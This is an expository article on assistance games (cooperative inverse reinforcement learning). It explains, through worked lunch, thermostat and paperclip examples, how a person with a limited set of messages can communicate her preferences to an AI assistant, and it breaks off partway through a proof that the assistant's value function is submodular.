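# Communicating Human Preferences to an AI Assistant Through a Limited Set of Messages

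## The setting: a person with few messages and an assistant that must act

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players, a person and an assistant, who share a reward but have different information. Only the person knows what she wants, and the assistant can learn this only from her actions, such as typing words, pressing a button or moving an object. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to work out how a machine should act for someone whose aims it cannot observe. Many of them call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.

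In most real cases the person can tell the assistant only a small part of what she wants. The problem is severe for somebody who operates a computer with two switches, but somebody with a full keyboard has it too, because nobody writes down everything they want from a week's holiday before asking for an itinerary. The assistant still has to act. How well the two of them do depends on which messages are available, what the person uses each one for, and how the assistant responds.

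### Six wishes, three dishes, two switches

A small example is enough to show most of the theory at work. A person wants lunch, and an assistant in the kitchen will bring her one dish. She has one of six wishes, numbered 1 to 6, and all six are equally likely. A dish that satisfies her wish pays 1 and any other dish pays 0:

| Dish | Wish 1 | Wish 2 | Wish 3 | Wish 4 | Wish 5 | Wish 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
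| Soup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pasta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She cannot talk to the kitchen. Instead, she presses one of two unlabelled switches, left or right, exactly once. This gives her two possible messages for six possible wishes.

### The parts of the game

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study an assistance game that the two players repeat over many rounds, with finite sets of preferences, messages and actions. One round of that game, together with a probability for each preference, has these parts:

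- a preference $\theta$, which fixes how good each outcome is for the person (in the example, the number of her wish), and a prior $p(\theta)$, the probability of each preference before anyone has done anything;
- a set of messages $m$, which are the things the person can do that the assistant will notice;
- a set of actions $a$ for the assistant;
- a reward $r(m, a; \theta)$, a single number that both players receive.

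First, $\theta$ is drawn from the prior, and the person sees it. She then sends a message. The assistant sees the message but not $\theta$, and picks an action. Both then receive the reward $r(m, a; \theta)$. The reward depends on the message as well as the action because in some settings the message itself matters. In the lunch example, the person cares only about what arrives, not which switch she presses.

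The rule by which the person picks a message for each preference is the human policy, $\pi_H$. The rule by which the assistant picks an action for each message is the assistant policy, $\pi_A$. Together they make a code, and the value of a code is the reward it earns on average over the prior:

$$V(\pi_H, \pi_A) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, r\big(\pi_H(\theta),\, \pi_A(\pi_H(\theta));\, \theta\big)$$

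The lunch example has $2^6 = 64$ human policies and $3^2 = 9$ assistant policies, which makes 576 codes, few enough to check by brute force. But the number of codes grows exponentially with the number of preferences and messages, and finding the best one is hard in general.

### How the assistant reads a message

Suppose the assistant knows the human policy. Its best response, meaning the assistant policy with the highest value against that human policy, then takes two steps. The assistant updates the prior by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the preferences under which the person would have been likely to send this message:

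$$p(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\pi_H(m \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(m \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}$$

Here $\pi_H(m \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a person with preference $\theta$ sends $m$, which allows for a person who sometimes varies her choice. The assistant then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated probabilities:

$$\pi_A(m) \in \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid m)\, r(m, a; \theta)$$

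Suppose the person presses left when her wish has an odd number and right when it has an even one. If she presses left, the wish is 1, 3 or 5, each with probability 1/3. Soup satisfies two of these, rice two, and pasta one, so the assistant can satisfy her with probability at most 2/3. If she presses right, the wish is 2, 4 or 6, and the maximum is again 2/3, with soup or pasta. The value of the code is therefore 2/3. An assistant without the switches could also get 2/3 by serving soup every day. The message halves the number of possible wishes but does not help the assistant, because it does not separate the wishes that call for different dishes.

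If she presses left for wishes 1 to 3 and right for wishes 4 to 6, the assistant serves rice when she presses left and pasta when she presses right, and the value is 1.

The person's own best response is easier to work out, since she has nothing to infer. For each wish she looks at what each switch would bring her and presses the one that brings the better dish. The two best responses can still hold each other in a bad place. If she presses by odd and even, an assistant that always serves soup is playing a best response; and against an assistant that always serves soup, no way of pressing is better than any other. Neither player gains by changing alone, and they stay at 2/3 although 1 was available. (Had the assistant broken its ties the other way, with rice on left and pasta on right, her best response would have taken them straight to the perfect code.)

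*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works through the same calculation with a preference, $\theta$, that can take any value between 0 and 1. A person and a robot make office supplies, and the reward is $\theta$ for each paperclip plus $1 - \theta$ for each staple. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. With a uniform prior, a robot that sees two staples can infer only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for ninety paperclips.

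The robot needs only the mean here because the reward is linear in $\theta$. The mean is not enough for the wish numbers in the lunch example. If the assistant had narrowed the possibilities to wishes 1 and 6, using their mean of 3.5 would lead it to choose soup, which satisfies neither wish.

### What the model takes for granted

The calculation rests on three assumptions. The person knows $\theta$, both players know the prior, and both receive the same reward.

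People may not always know $\theta$. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who finds two options incomparable, for example because she judges them by two conflicting standards. If forced to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes she has a settled preference will treat the reversal as an error, even though she had no ranking to report.

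The common prior is a strong assumption for any assistant that meets strangers, and a builder would normally have to estimate that prior from data. The shared reward instead describes the assistant that a designer would like to build. We can't tell from the model whether a particular trained system has that objective.

In this model, the two players need not have agreed on a code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the best pair of policies is what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned $\theta$, and they call it infeasible in practice to program both sides. The value of the best code is therefore an upper bound on what the two can achieve.

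### Where the model came from

The idea of an assistant that infers a hidden goal is older than the name CIRL. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe a person who picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to reach, and an assistant that sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing on its turn. All rewards are defined from the person's point of view. Fern and colleagues tested such assistants with people in two game-like environments and on finding folders on a desktop computer. In all three, the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort. They had presented an earlier version in a conference paper of the same title, with uses ranging from organising office tasks to helping people with dementia.

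In that model the person's policy, good or bad, is a fixed part of the environment and does not respond to the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player who chooses her policy too. At each step of their game, both players see the current state, act at the same time, observe each other's action and collect the same reward. They treat the hidden-goal model as a special case of theirs and say that the two differ in how they treat the human. Unlike a person who is part of the environment, a player has a reason to make herself understood, and may give up a little reward now to teach the assistant something. In the lunch example, the person now chooses whether to use the odd-and-even rule, and she could choose a better one.

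*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the assumption that the person acts with perfect rationality and cut computation by an exponential factor. The examples still stayed small for years. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals, and introduces a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, built in the block-building computer game Minecraft. The person sees a plan of a house, the assistant does not, and both place and break blocks. In simulation, a model of a human builder working alone completed 71% of the house in about 200 block actions. With the assistant, the builder took 158 actions and 80% of the house was completed. The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real participants needed.

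This is good evidence that the assistance game is usable well beyond toy problems. It is weaker evidence about the common prior, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant already had a good idea of what people might want.

### How it differs from other signalling games

Game theorists have long studied games in which a sender knows something and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The closest to the assistance game is the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which both players always get the same reward. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the smallest case: two states of the world, two signals and two acts, with a reward of 1 to both players when the act matches the state. The signals have no meaning at the start. There are two perfect codes, which differ only in which signal stands for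 which state, and nothing in the game favours either. Likewise, exactly two of the 576 codes in the lunch example have value 1, and they differ only in which switch stands for rice.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues classify such communication games as a kind of assistance game. Assistance games are broader because a message may carry its own reward. Lunch resembles Lewis's game in that pressing carries no reward or penalty, but it differs from the version in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), where exactly one action is rewarded in each state. In Lunch, rice and soup both satisfy wish 2. This overlap between actions lets the person accomplish a lot with few messages.

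Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study what happens when the two players' interests diverge. A better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Suppose the fact is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to that number, the sender wants an action 0.1 higher, and each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they want. Exact reporting is not an equilibrium, because a sender who saw 0.40 would claim 0.50. Even if more messages are available, the most informative equilibrium has just two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which the receiver answers with 0.15 and 0.65. The border is at 0.3 because a sender who sees exactly that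 number wants 0.4, and both answers miss 0.4 by 0.25.

Without the 0.1, the vagueness comes only from the limited vocabulary. With two messages the best border is 0.5, and each additional message makes the answer more precise. This is the situation in an assistance game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the game theorist's central question as whether informative communication is self-enforcing. When the reward is shared, informing the assistant needs no enforcement, and the question becomes which code to use. A shared reward does not guarantee a good code, though. The lunch players can still end up in what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, where the messages are unrelated to anything and the receiver ignores them. In that case, she presses at random and gets soup every day.

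Benavoli and colleagues formalize the assistance game as a signalling game and prove that the honest message is always best for a person whose only weakness is that she cannot tell close options apart. But if her choices contain random slips, and she can foresee a slip in a single round of play, she may do better by misleading the assistant. In their game, each message states which of two options she prefers, so it is clear which messages are honest, whereas pressing an unlabelled switch can't be dishonest until a code gives the press a meaning.

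### Four ways in which a channel can be limited

A channel can fall short in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

**Few messages.** A hospital patient with one call button may want water, pain relief or help to the bathroom. When she presses it, the nurse learns only that she wants something. In the model, there are likewise too few messages to distinguish all the preferences that call for different actions. The lunch example has just enough messages. With two switches, the person cannot signal which of six wishes she has, but she can signal whether the kitchen should send rice or pasta, and at least one of those dishes satisfies each wish. With only one switch, she could tell the kitchen nothing, and the best possible value would fall to 2/3.

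**Noise.** A waiter calls an order across a loud kitchen, and the cook hears "fifteen" for "fifty". The message that arrives is not always the one that the person sent, and the assistant has to allow for this in Bayes' rule. Suppose that one press in ten at lunch registers as the other switch. Under the rice-and-pasta code, a signal from the left switch now means wishes 1 to 3 with probability 0.9. Rice is still the best reply and the value drops to 0.9. If between one third and two thirds of presses went wrong, the assistant would do better to ignore the switches and serve soup. (Beyond two thirds it should read each switch as the other.)

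The person's judgments can also be noisy. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who compares two options and misjudges the value of each by a random error. She is equally likely to pick either of two equally good options, and she picks the better one about 76% of the time when their values differ by one standard deviation of the error.

**Time and effort.** A homeowner could write her decorator ten pages on what she likes, but it would take her a weekend. She has plenty of messages and they arrive intact, but sending them takes time or effort. The simplest model subtracts a penalty for the message, $c(m)$, from the value of the outcome, $u(a; \theta)$, so the reward is $r(m, a; \theta) = u(a; \theta) - c(m)$. Benavoli and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the length of the message.

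**Messages that change the world.** When a person starts chopping onions for dinner, her helper learns something about the dish, and the onions are now chopped, which is useful if she wants a stew and a waste if she wants pancakes. Assigning each message a fixed value would miss this, because the value of the act apart from what it communicates depends on $\theta$ and on what the assistant does next. In the Minecraft game, for example, the assistant builds a wall too high and the person breaks one block at the top, which both shows the assistant what she wants and makes one of the needed repairs. Laidlaw and colleagues observed their assistant infer the correct height from that single act and remove the other surplus blocks itself.

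## How much value a channel of a given size can deliver

Two numbers limit what the best code for a channel can achieve. One is the value when the person sends nothing, so the assistant takes the action that does best on average over the prior. The other is the value when the assistant knows $\theta$. If $u(a;\theta)$ is what action $a$ is worth to a person with preference $\theta$, and messages are free, the two are

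$$V_{\text{none}} = \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a;\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{full}} = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\max_a u(a;\theta).$$

In the lunch example, $V_{\text{none}}$ is 4/6 (soup every day) and $V_{\text{full}}$ is 1. The rice-and-pasta code already reaches 1, so a third switch would add nothing. Communication is worth at most the gap of 1/3, so she would do better to leave the switches alone if pressing one took more effort than a third of a satisfied lunch is worth to her.

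The same two numbers are easy to work out for the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, leaving aside the two items the person makes herself. A robot that learns nothing should make 50 of each item, for an expected reward of 50. A robot that knows $\theta$ makes 90 paperclips when $\theta$ is above 5/9, 90 staples when it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between, for an average reward of 67.8. With the signalling rule from the previous section, whose message changes at $\theta$ = 1/3 and 2/3, the robot gets 66.7 on average, about 94% of the gain possible from communication.

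### Messages need not outnumber actions

If messages are free and arrive intact, the person never needs more messages than the assistant has actions, however many preferences she might have. When two messages lead to the same action, she can drop one and send the other in its place without changing the outcome. She can repeat this until each remaining message leads to a different action. With one message for each action, she can always request the best action, which gives $V_{\text{full}}$. The kitchen has three dishes, so two bits are enough even for a person with a million possible preferences.

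When there are only $k$ messages, and $k$ is smaller than the number of actions, the two players have to choose which actions get a name. The best they can do is

$$V_k = \max_{S \subseteq A,\ |S| \le k}\ \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\max_{a \in S} u(a;\theta),$$

where $A$ is the assistant's full set of actions and $S$ is the part of it that the person can ask for. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues work with a version of this in which every reward is 0 or 1 and all preferences are equally likely. There, $V_k$ is the largest share of the preferences that $k$ actions can cover between them. One dish covers at most four of the six wishes at lunch, and rice and pasta together cover all six. (The next section deals with how to find the best $k$ actions in a large game.)

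The lunch example favors small channels. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also describe games in which each preference requires a different action. With $N$ equally likely preferences, $k$ messages then achieve only $k/N$, so two switches would satisfy two wishes in six. The same number of messages achieves more if some preferences are much more common than others. Suppose callers to a help line have six possible problems, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. A menu with buttons for the three most common problems can send 80% of callers to the right desk.

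The argument assumes that the person can tell which action is best for her. A patient can describe a pain but usually can't name the right drug, because she lacks the doctor's knowledge. The argument also helps little when there are very many actions. The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than $10^{400}$ possible goal houses, and if all of them were equally likely, naming the right one would take about 1,300 bits. The average would be far lower with a prior that favours the kinds of house people actually build, and lower still if the code only had to identify roughly the right house.

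### Preferences on a continuous scale

In the lunch example, a dish either satisfies the person's wish or does not, but a thermostat setting can be roughly right. Suppose a person's ideal temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 16 and 24 degrees, and rescale it to a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The assistant picks a setting $a$ on the same scale, and the shared loss for the person and the assistant is $(a-\theta)^2$, the negative of the reward. An assistant that knows $\theta$ can choose $a=\theta$, which gives a loss of 0.

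With $k$ messages, the best code divides the scale into $k$ equal intervals. The person reports which interval contains her preference, and the assistant answers with that interval's midpoint. The mean squared distance between points in an interval of width $w$ and its midpoint is $w^2/12$. Here $w = 1/k$, so the loss is $1/(12k^2)$.

| Messages | Bits | Loss | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
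| 1 | 0 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 2.3 degrees |
| 2 | 1 | 1/48 ≈ 0.021 | 1.2 degrees |
| 4 | 2 | 1/192 ≈ 0.0052 | 0.58 degrees |
| 8 | 3 | 1/768 ≈ 0.0013 | 0.29 degrees |

If she has only one message to choose from, it gives the assistant no information, so the top row is the no-message case. Each additional bit halves the typical error and cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value.

The intervals should be equal because an interval of width $w$ contributes $w^3/12$ to the total loss, so widening one of two equal intervals adds more loss than narrowing the other removes. In the Crawford and Sobel example in the previous section, a conflict of interest moved the border between two messages from 0.5 to 0.3, which raised the receiver's loss from 0.021 to 0.031.

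How the assistant answers matters as much as how precisely the person speaks. Suppose she says "at least 20 degrees", meaning somewhere between 20 and 22, and the assistant sets the thermostat to exactly 20. The mean squared distance from the edge of an interval of width $w$ is $w^2/3$, so with $k$ messages, an assistant that always answers with the edge has a loss of $1/(3k^2)$. This is four times the loss from answering with the midpoint. An assistant that answers with the midpoint would have the same loss with half as many messages, so reading the words too literally loses one bit.

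Most requests involve more than one scale. For a holiday there might be the budget, the temperature, the amount of walking, the size of the crowds and so on. Take $d$ such scales, independent and uniform, and add up the squared errors. If the two players divide the space of preferences into a grid of $k$ equal cubes, each side has length $k^{-1/d}$ and the loss is

$$\frac{d}{12}\,k^{-2/d}.$$

Cutting this loss to a quarter means halving every side of every cube, which takes $2^d$ times as many messages, or $d$ more bits. With ten scales, the loss is 0.83 when the person sends nothing. If she uses her first bit on one scale, the loss falls only to 0.77, and it takes ten bits to reach 0.21. Using better shapes than cubes doesn't help much. A ball has the lowest mean squared distance from its centre of any region of the same volume, and even for balls of volume $1/k$ that distance falls only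 as $k^{-2/d}$.

This is probably too pessimistic for real holidays. Someone who cares a lot about two of the ten scales and little about the rest has, in practice, a two-dimensional preference. The scales may also be correlated, so that a person who wants a small budget also tends to want a particular sort of place. The channel size needed depends on how many ways people differ independently and strongly enough to matter.

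### Voronoi languages

The general theory of such codes comes from economics and linguistics. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) studies a sender who privately knows a point in a bounded convex region of any dimension and can send one word from a finite list. The receiver hears the word and answers with a point. Both lose more the further apart the two points are. The choice of word affects their losses only through the receiver's answer, and no word has a meaning at the start.

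Suppose the receiver has a fixed answer for each word, which Jäger and colleagues call the word's prototype. The sender's best response is to send the word whose prototype is nearest to her own point. This divides the region into cells, just as assigning every house to its nearest fire station divides a city. The division is called a Voronoi tessellation. The receiver's best response is to answer each word with the best single estimate for its cell, which under squared loss is the mean. A code that meets both conditions is a Voronoi language.

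Jäger and colleagues prove that a best code always exists, that it is a Voronoi language, and that it uses every word. Neither player can gain by randomising. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the cells are convex, so if a person would use the same word for two preferences, she should use it for every preference on the line segment between them.

A Voronoi language need not be the best code. The Voronoi languages that use every word are exactly the strict Nash equilibria of the game, meaning the codes in which either player would do worse by changing alone. For example, a person's preference for temperature and brightness might be a point in a unit square. With no message, the loss is 1/6, or 0.167. If her two messages mean "warmer half" and "cooler half", the loss is 5/48, or 0.104. If they mean "more warmth than light" and "more light than warmth", the border runs along the diagonal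 and the loss is 1/9, or 0.111. Both codes are strict equilibria, even though the second has a higher loss.

The diagonal code is at least fragile. Jäger and colleagues model a large population of players in which more successful codes spread, and a slight tilt of the diagonal border starts a drift away from it. Other inefficient codes survive such disturbances. If the square is stretched so that the temperature scale is 1.2 times as long as the brightness scale, the better two-message code splits temperature, for a loss of 0.113, whereas splitting brightness gives 0.141. But the brightness code is also stable until the ratio of the sides reaches $\sqrt{3/2}$, about 1.22. No small change would help two players who started with it, even though their loss is nearly a quarter higher than it need be.

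The best layouts are harder to compute with more words. For three words on the unit square, the simulations in *Voronoi Languages* settled on one cell along one side and two cells sharing the rest, which gives a loss of about 0.066. Small grids of squares kept their shape, but large ones turned into honeycombs. On a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that it has no borders, the loss with $n$ words is about $0.192/n$ for triangles, $0.167/n$ for squares and $0.160/n$ for hexagons. Switching from squares to hexagons would therefore reduce the loss by about 4%, while doubling the number of words would halve it. When some preferences were more common than others, the simulated codes used narrow words for the common ones and broad words for the rare ones.

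All this depends on the loss growing with distance. The six wishes in the lunch example have no distances between them, so a good code could put wishes 1 and 6 under one message if a single dish suited both.

### Noisy messages

If a switch press at lunch registers as the other switch with probability $\varepsilon$, the rice-and-pasta code is worth $1-\varepsilon$, because rice and pasta never satisfy the same wish. Serving soup every day is worth 2/3, so it is the better choice once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3.

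The assistant could also hedge by answering one switch with soup and the other with pasta. This always satisfies wishes 4 and 5, satisfies wishes 2, 3 and 6 only if the press registers correctly, and never satisfies wish 1. Its value is $(5-3\varepsilon)/6$, which equals that of both alternatives at $\varepsilon = 1/3$ and is lower than that of at least one of them everywhere else. Hedging is therefore never better than both alternatives, so the assistant should trust the switches completely when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/3$ and ignore them when it is above.

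Under squared loss, the response to noise is more gradual. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (Bauch, 2023) adds noise to Voronoi languages: with some probability, a random word replaces the sender's. The sender should still send the word with the nearest answer, as she would without noise, because her choice matters only when the word gets through. The receiver should move each answer towards the one he would give with no message.

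If one message in ten arrives as the other in the two-message thermostat example, the border between the messages stays in the middle, but the assistant should answer 18.4 or 21.6 degrees instead of 18 or 22. The loss is then 0.043, compared with 0.046 if the assistant ignores the noise and 0.021 on a clean channel. The adjustment is worth making, but it removes only about a tenth of the loss that the noise adds.

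Bauch mainly studies a receiver who doesn't know how noisy the channel is and guards against the worst case within some range of noise levels. Such a receiver may plan one answer to a word in advance but, after hearing the word, prefer an answer closer to the one it would give with no message, because the worst case is now that the word was an error. An assistant built to be cautious in this way would respond less to what people tell it than its designers had planned.

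The sender can ignore the noise only if errors are equally likely whatever she sends. Often they are not. For example, a person with a tremor who aims for one button in a row is more likely to hit its neighbour than the button at the far end. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* covers this case. If confusing two preferences would have bad consequences, their messages should be hard to mix up, so "with nuts" and "without nuts" should be at opposite ends of the row. The sender may also have to use the words for average preferences less often, to make more room for the extreme ones.

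How the assistant should interpret a message also depends on the stakes. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (Hernández and von Stengel, 2014) studies a game in which both players gain only if the receiver identifies the true state. The receiver should pick the state with the highest product of three numbers: its prior probability, the payoff for identifying it correctly, and the probability of the received signal if that state were true. Suppose a hospital patient can signal "routine" or "urgent", one signal in ten is received as the other, and nine calls in ten are routine. The nurse sees "routine". If recognising an emergency is worth 20 times as much as recognising a routine call, the products are 0.81 for routine and 0.2 for urgent, so the nurse should believe the signal. If it is worth 100 times as much, the product for urgent rises to 1.0, and the nurse should treat every call as an emergency.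 Signalling "routine" then has no effect, even though the error rate is unchanged.

A person can also buy reliability with extra messages. If she presses her switch three times at lunch and the assistant goes by the majority, an error rate of 10% per press falls to 2.8%, and the value rises from 0.9 to 0.972. But nothing guarantees that two players will use three presses in this way. Hernández and von Stengel prove that on a channel with two symbols and independent errors, every code is an equilibrium, whatever its quality, provided that the receiver decodes optimally and breaks ties consistently. For example, she might press left, left, right for rice and left, left, left for pasta. Only the last press carries any information, so the value is back to 0.9, and neither player can improve on this alone. (On channels with three or more symbols some codes fail to be equilibria, but a code that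 no change to a single codeword can improve always is one.)

### Lower bounds on the bits that alignment needs

Two recent analyses concern the minimum amount of communication that people and AI systems need under any protocol. Both contain proofs and are easy to overinterpret.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents who have to agree about $M$ objectives. They agree when their expected values for each objective are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability above $1-\delta$. Reaching agreement requires at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of communication.

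The proof uses a hard case in which two agents each hold a number drawn uniformly from a long range, and the objective is proportional to their sum. If one agent sends $t$ bits about its number, the two agree within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2\varepsilon \cdot 2^t$. To keep the chance of failure at or below $\delta$, $t$ must therefore be at least $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, each objective requires at least 5.6 bits.

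For one person and one assistant, this matches the thermostat example. Halving the tolerance requires one more bit per objective, just as halving the error on $d$ scales requires $d$ more bits. The factor $N^2$ seems less well justified, because it comes from adding up the bits needed for every pair of agents and assumes that no bit can serve two pairs at once. In the hard case, the agents could instead send their numbers to one agent in the group, who would send back the total. The number of bits would then grow roughly in proportion to $N$.

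The bound is also a worst case. Nayebi proves that no protocol does better for some objectives and priors, which may not include those in the lunch example. The more alarming conclusion, that communication grows with the number of possible states of the task, comes from an upper bound. For two agents and one objective, $O(D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2))$ messages are enough, where $D$ is the number of states. One protocol achieves this, but a better one may exist. The $D$ term covers the messages that agents with different priors use to arrive at a common one. Nayebi builds on an earlier theorem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which shows that if the agents start with a common prior, as in an assistance game, $O(1/(\delta\varepsilon^2))$ messages are enough, however many states there are.

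Another, more basic difference is that Nayebi's agents have to agree on how much reward to expect, because Nayebi treats CIRL as a special case by taking the shared reward as the objective. An assistant does not need that number to act well. It needs only one bit from a person to decide which of two restaurants to book, even if agreeing on how much she will enjoy the evening would take six.

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, a preprint, starts from limits on memory. An agent with little memory cannot tell some histories of observations apart, and Nixon groups the histories that an agent of a given size must confuse into classes. Let the sender have $|Q_A|$ classes and the receiver $|Q_B|$, with each of the receiver's classes a union of some of the sender's. If the sender visits all its classes equally often, the critical rate is

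$$R_{\text{crit}} = \log_2|Q_A| - \log_2|Q_B|$$

bits per time step. Below this rate, the receiver's behaviour cannot fully match the sender's intent. The proof is a counting argument. If one of the receiver's classes contains more than $2^R$ of the sender's, then $R$ bits cannot separate them all, and the receiver treats some situations alike that the sender would treat differently. In one small test environment the counts are 781 and 289, so the critical rate is about 1.4 bits, and in simulation the mismatch dropped sharply near that rate.

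The theorem assumes that the channel is noiseless and that both agents' classes come from a single history. Nixon's guarantee for rates above the threshold also assumes that successive classes are independent of one another and that the receiver's actions do not affect what the sender observes. A further lower bound holds only in the limit as the horizon grows and the tolerated mismatch shrinks in proportion.

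Nixon applies the result to human–AI alignment with the AI as the sender and the human, who has less capacity, as the receiver. In an assistance game, the person is the sender and the assistant is the receiver. If the assistant has the larger capacity, the formula gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. The assistant's limitation in this game is that it doesn't know $\theta$, and more memory would not change that. A simpler version of the counting argument still applies, because $R$ bits can select among at most $2^R$ different actions.

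Nixon also discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each choice conveys at most one bit. Nixon suggests that the amount of feedback needed for alignment should grow linearly with the gap in capacity and logarithmically with the accuracy required. He calls this a qualitative implication, and it can't be quantified until someone finds a way to count the classes of a real person or language model. Applying the theorem here is also awkward because the feedback travels from the person to the model, whereas the theorem is about messages from the model to the person.

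### Why the number of bits does not fix the value

Counting bits gives every distinction equal weight. The odd-and-even rule at lunch sends a full bit but is worth no more than sending no message. The rice-and-pasta code has a value of 0.9 on switches with a 10% error rate, even though it gets only about 0.53 bits through by the usual measure of information theory.

A rule with more messages can earn less. In the paperclip game, the three-message rule with borders at 1/3 and 2/3 earned the robot 66.7. If the person used only two messages, one for $\theta$ below 1/2 and one for $\theta$ above it, the robot would make 90 staples or 90 paperclips and earn 67.5. The three-message rule earned less because of where its borders lay. With borders at 4/9 and 5/9, three messages would earn the full 67.8.

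Formal studies of communication therefore measure a channel's size and its value separately. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) describes two players who send bits to a third, who then acts. It represents their policy as a binary tree, defines the policy's length as the tree's height, and defines its value separately. Nixon finds a related gap without considering rewards. When the sender visits some classes much more often than others, the rate needed can be as little as one nineteenth of the rate calculated from the number of classes.

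For a noiseless channel of $R$ bits with free messages, a designer wants to know $V_k$, where $k = 2^R$ is the number of messages. $V_k$ also depends on the prior and the rewards, so two channels of the same size can be worth very different amounts to two people, or to one person choosing a lunch and then a holiday.

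## Choosing the assistant's action for each message

A code has two halves, but a designer has to search over only one of them. The person's best response follows directly from the assistant's policy, and if she plays it, the value of that policy is

$$V(\pi_A) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\max_m\, r\big(m, \pi_A(m);\theta\big).$$

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues start from this simplification, which cuts the search in the lunch example from 576 codes to 9 assistant policies. A designer could instead search over human policies and work out the assistant's best response to each, but that search is usually much larger because there are usually many more preferences than messages. With 100 preferences, three messages and ten actions, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ human policies and only 1,000 assistant policies.

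The formula assumes that the person knows how the assistant will respond to each message. If the assistant answers left with rice and right with pasta, but she keeps pressing by odd and even, the value is 2/3 instead of 1.

The number of assistant policies also grows quickly. Ten messages and 100 actions already give $10^{20}$ policies, so a method for larger games needs some structure that lets it skip most of them.

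### A policy as a set of pairs

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write an assistant policy as a set of message-action pairs. The lunch example has two switches and three dishes, so there are six possible pairs. The rice-and-pasta policy is the set {(left, rice), (right, pasta)}. The set {(left, rice), (left, soup)} is not a policy, because it pairs the left switch with two dishes. A set is allowed if no message appears in it twice. An allowed set may leave out a message, which means the assistant has not yet decided how to answer it. The lunch example has 16 allowed sets, namely the empty set, six single pairs and nine full policies.

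Mathematicians call a family of sets like this a matroid, which must meet two conditions. First, every subset of an allowed set must also be allowed. This is true here because removing a pair never makes a message appear twice. Second, whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, it must be possible to add some element of the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. This is true here because the larger set has a pair for some message that the smaller set leaves out, and that pair can be added.

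The matroid that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call the assistance matroid is a partition matroid, which is an especially simple kind. In a partition matroid, the elements are divided into separate groups, and the only rule is a limit on how many elements a set may take from each group. Here, each group contains the pairs that share a message, and the limit is one.

The next ingredient is a score for each set. The value of assistance is the best reward that a person with preference $\theta$ can get from the pairs in $S$:

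$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(m,a)\in S} r(m,a;\theta), \qquad V_\theta(\emptyset) = 0.$$

Let $V(S)$ be its average over the prior. If $S$ is a full policy, $V(S)$ equals $V(\pi_A)$ above. If $S$ leaves some messages out, the assistant can answer those with any action and the person can avoid sending them, so some code still achieves at least $V(S)$. Finding the best code therefore means finding the allowed set with the highest $V(S)$.

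### Why a pair adds less to a larger set

$V$ is submodular, which means that an added pair is worth no more when more pairs are already present. The proof takes only a few lines. Fix a preference $\theta$ and a new pair $x$, whose reward to a person with that preference is $r(x)$. Adding $x$ to a set $S$ helps her only if $r(x)$ is higher than the best reward she already had, so her gain is

$$\max\big(0,\; r(x) - V_\theta(S)\big).$$

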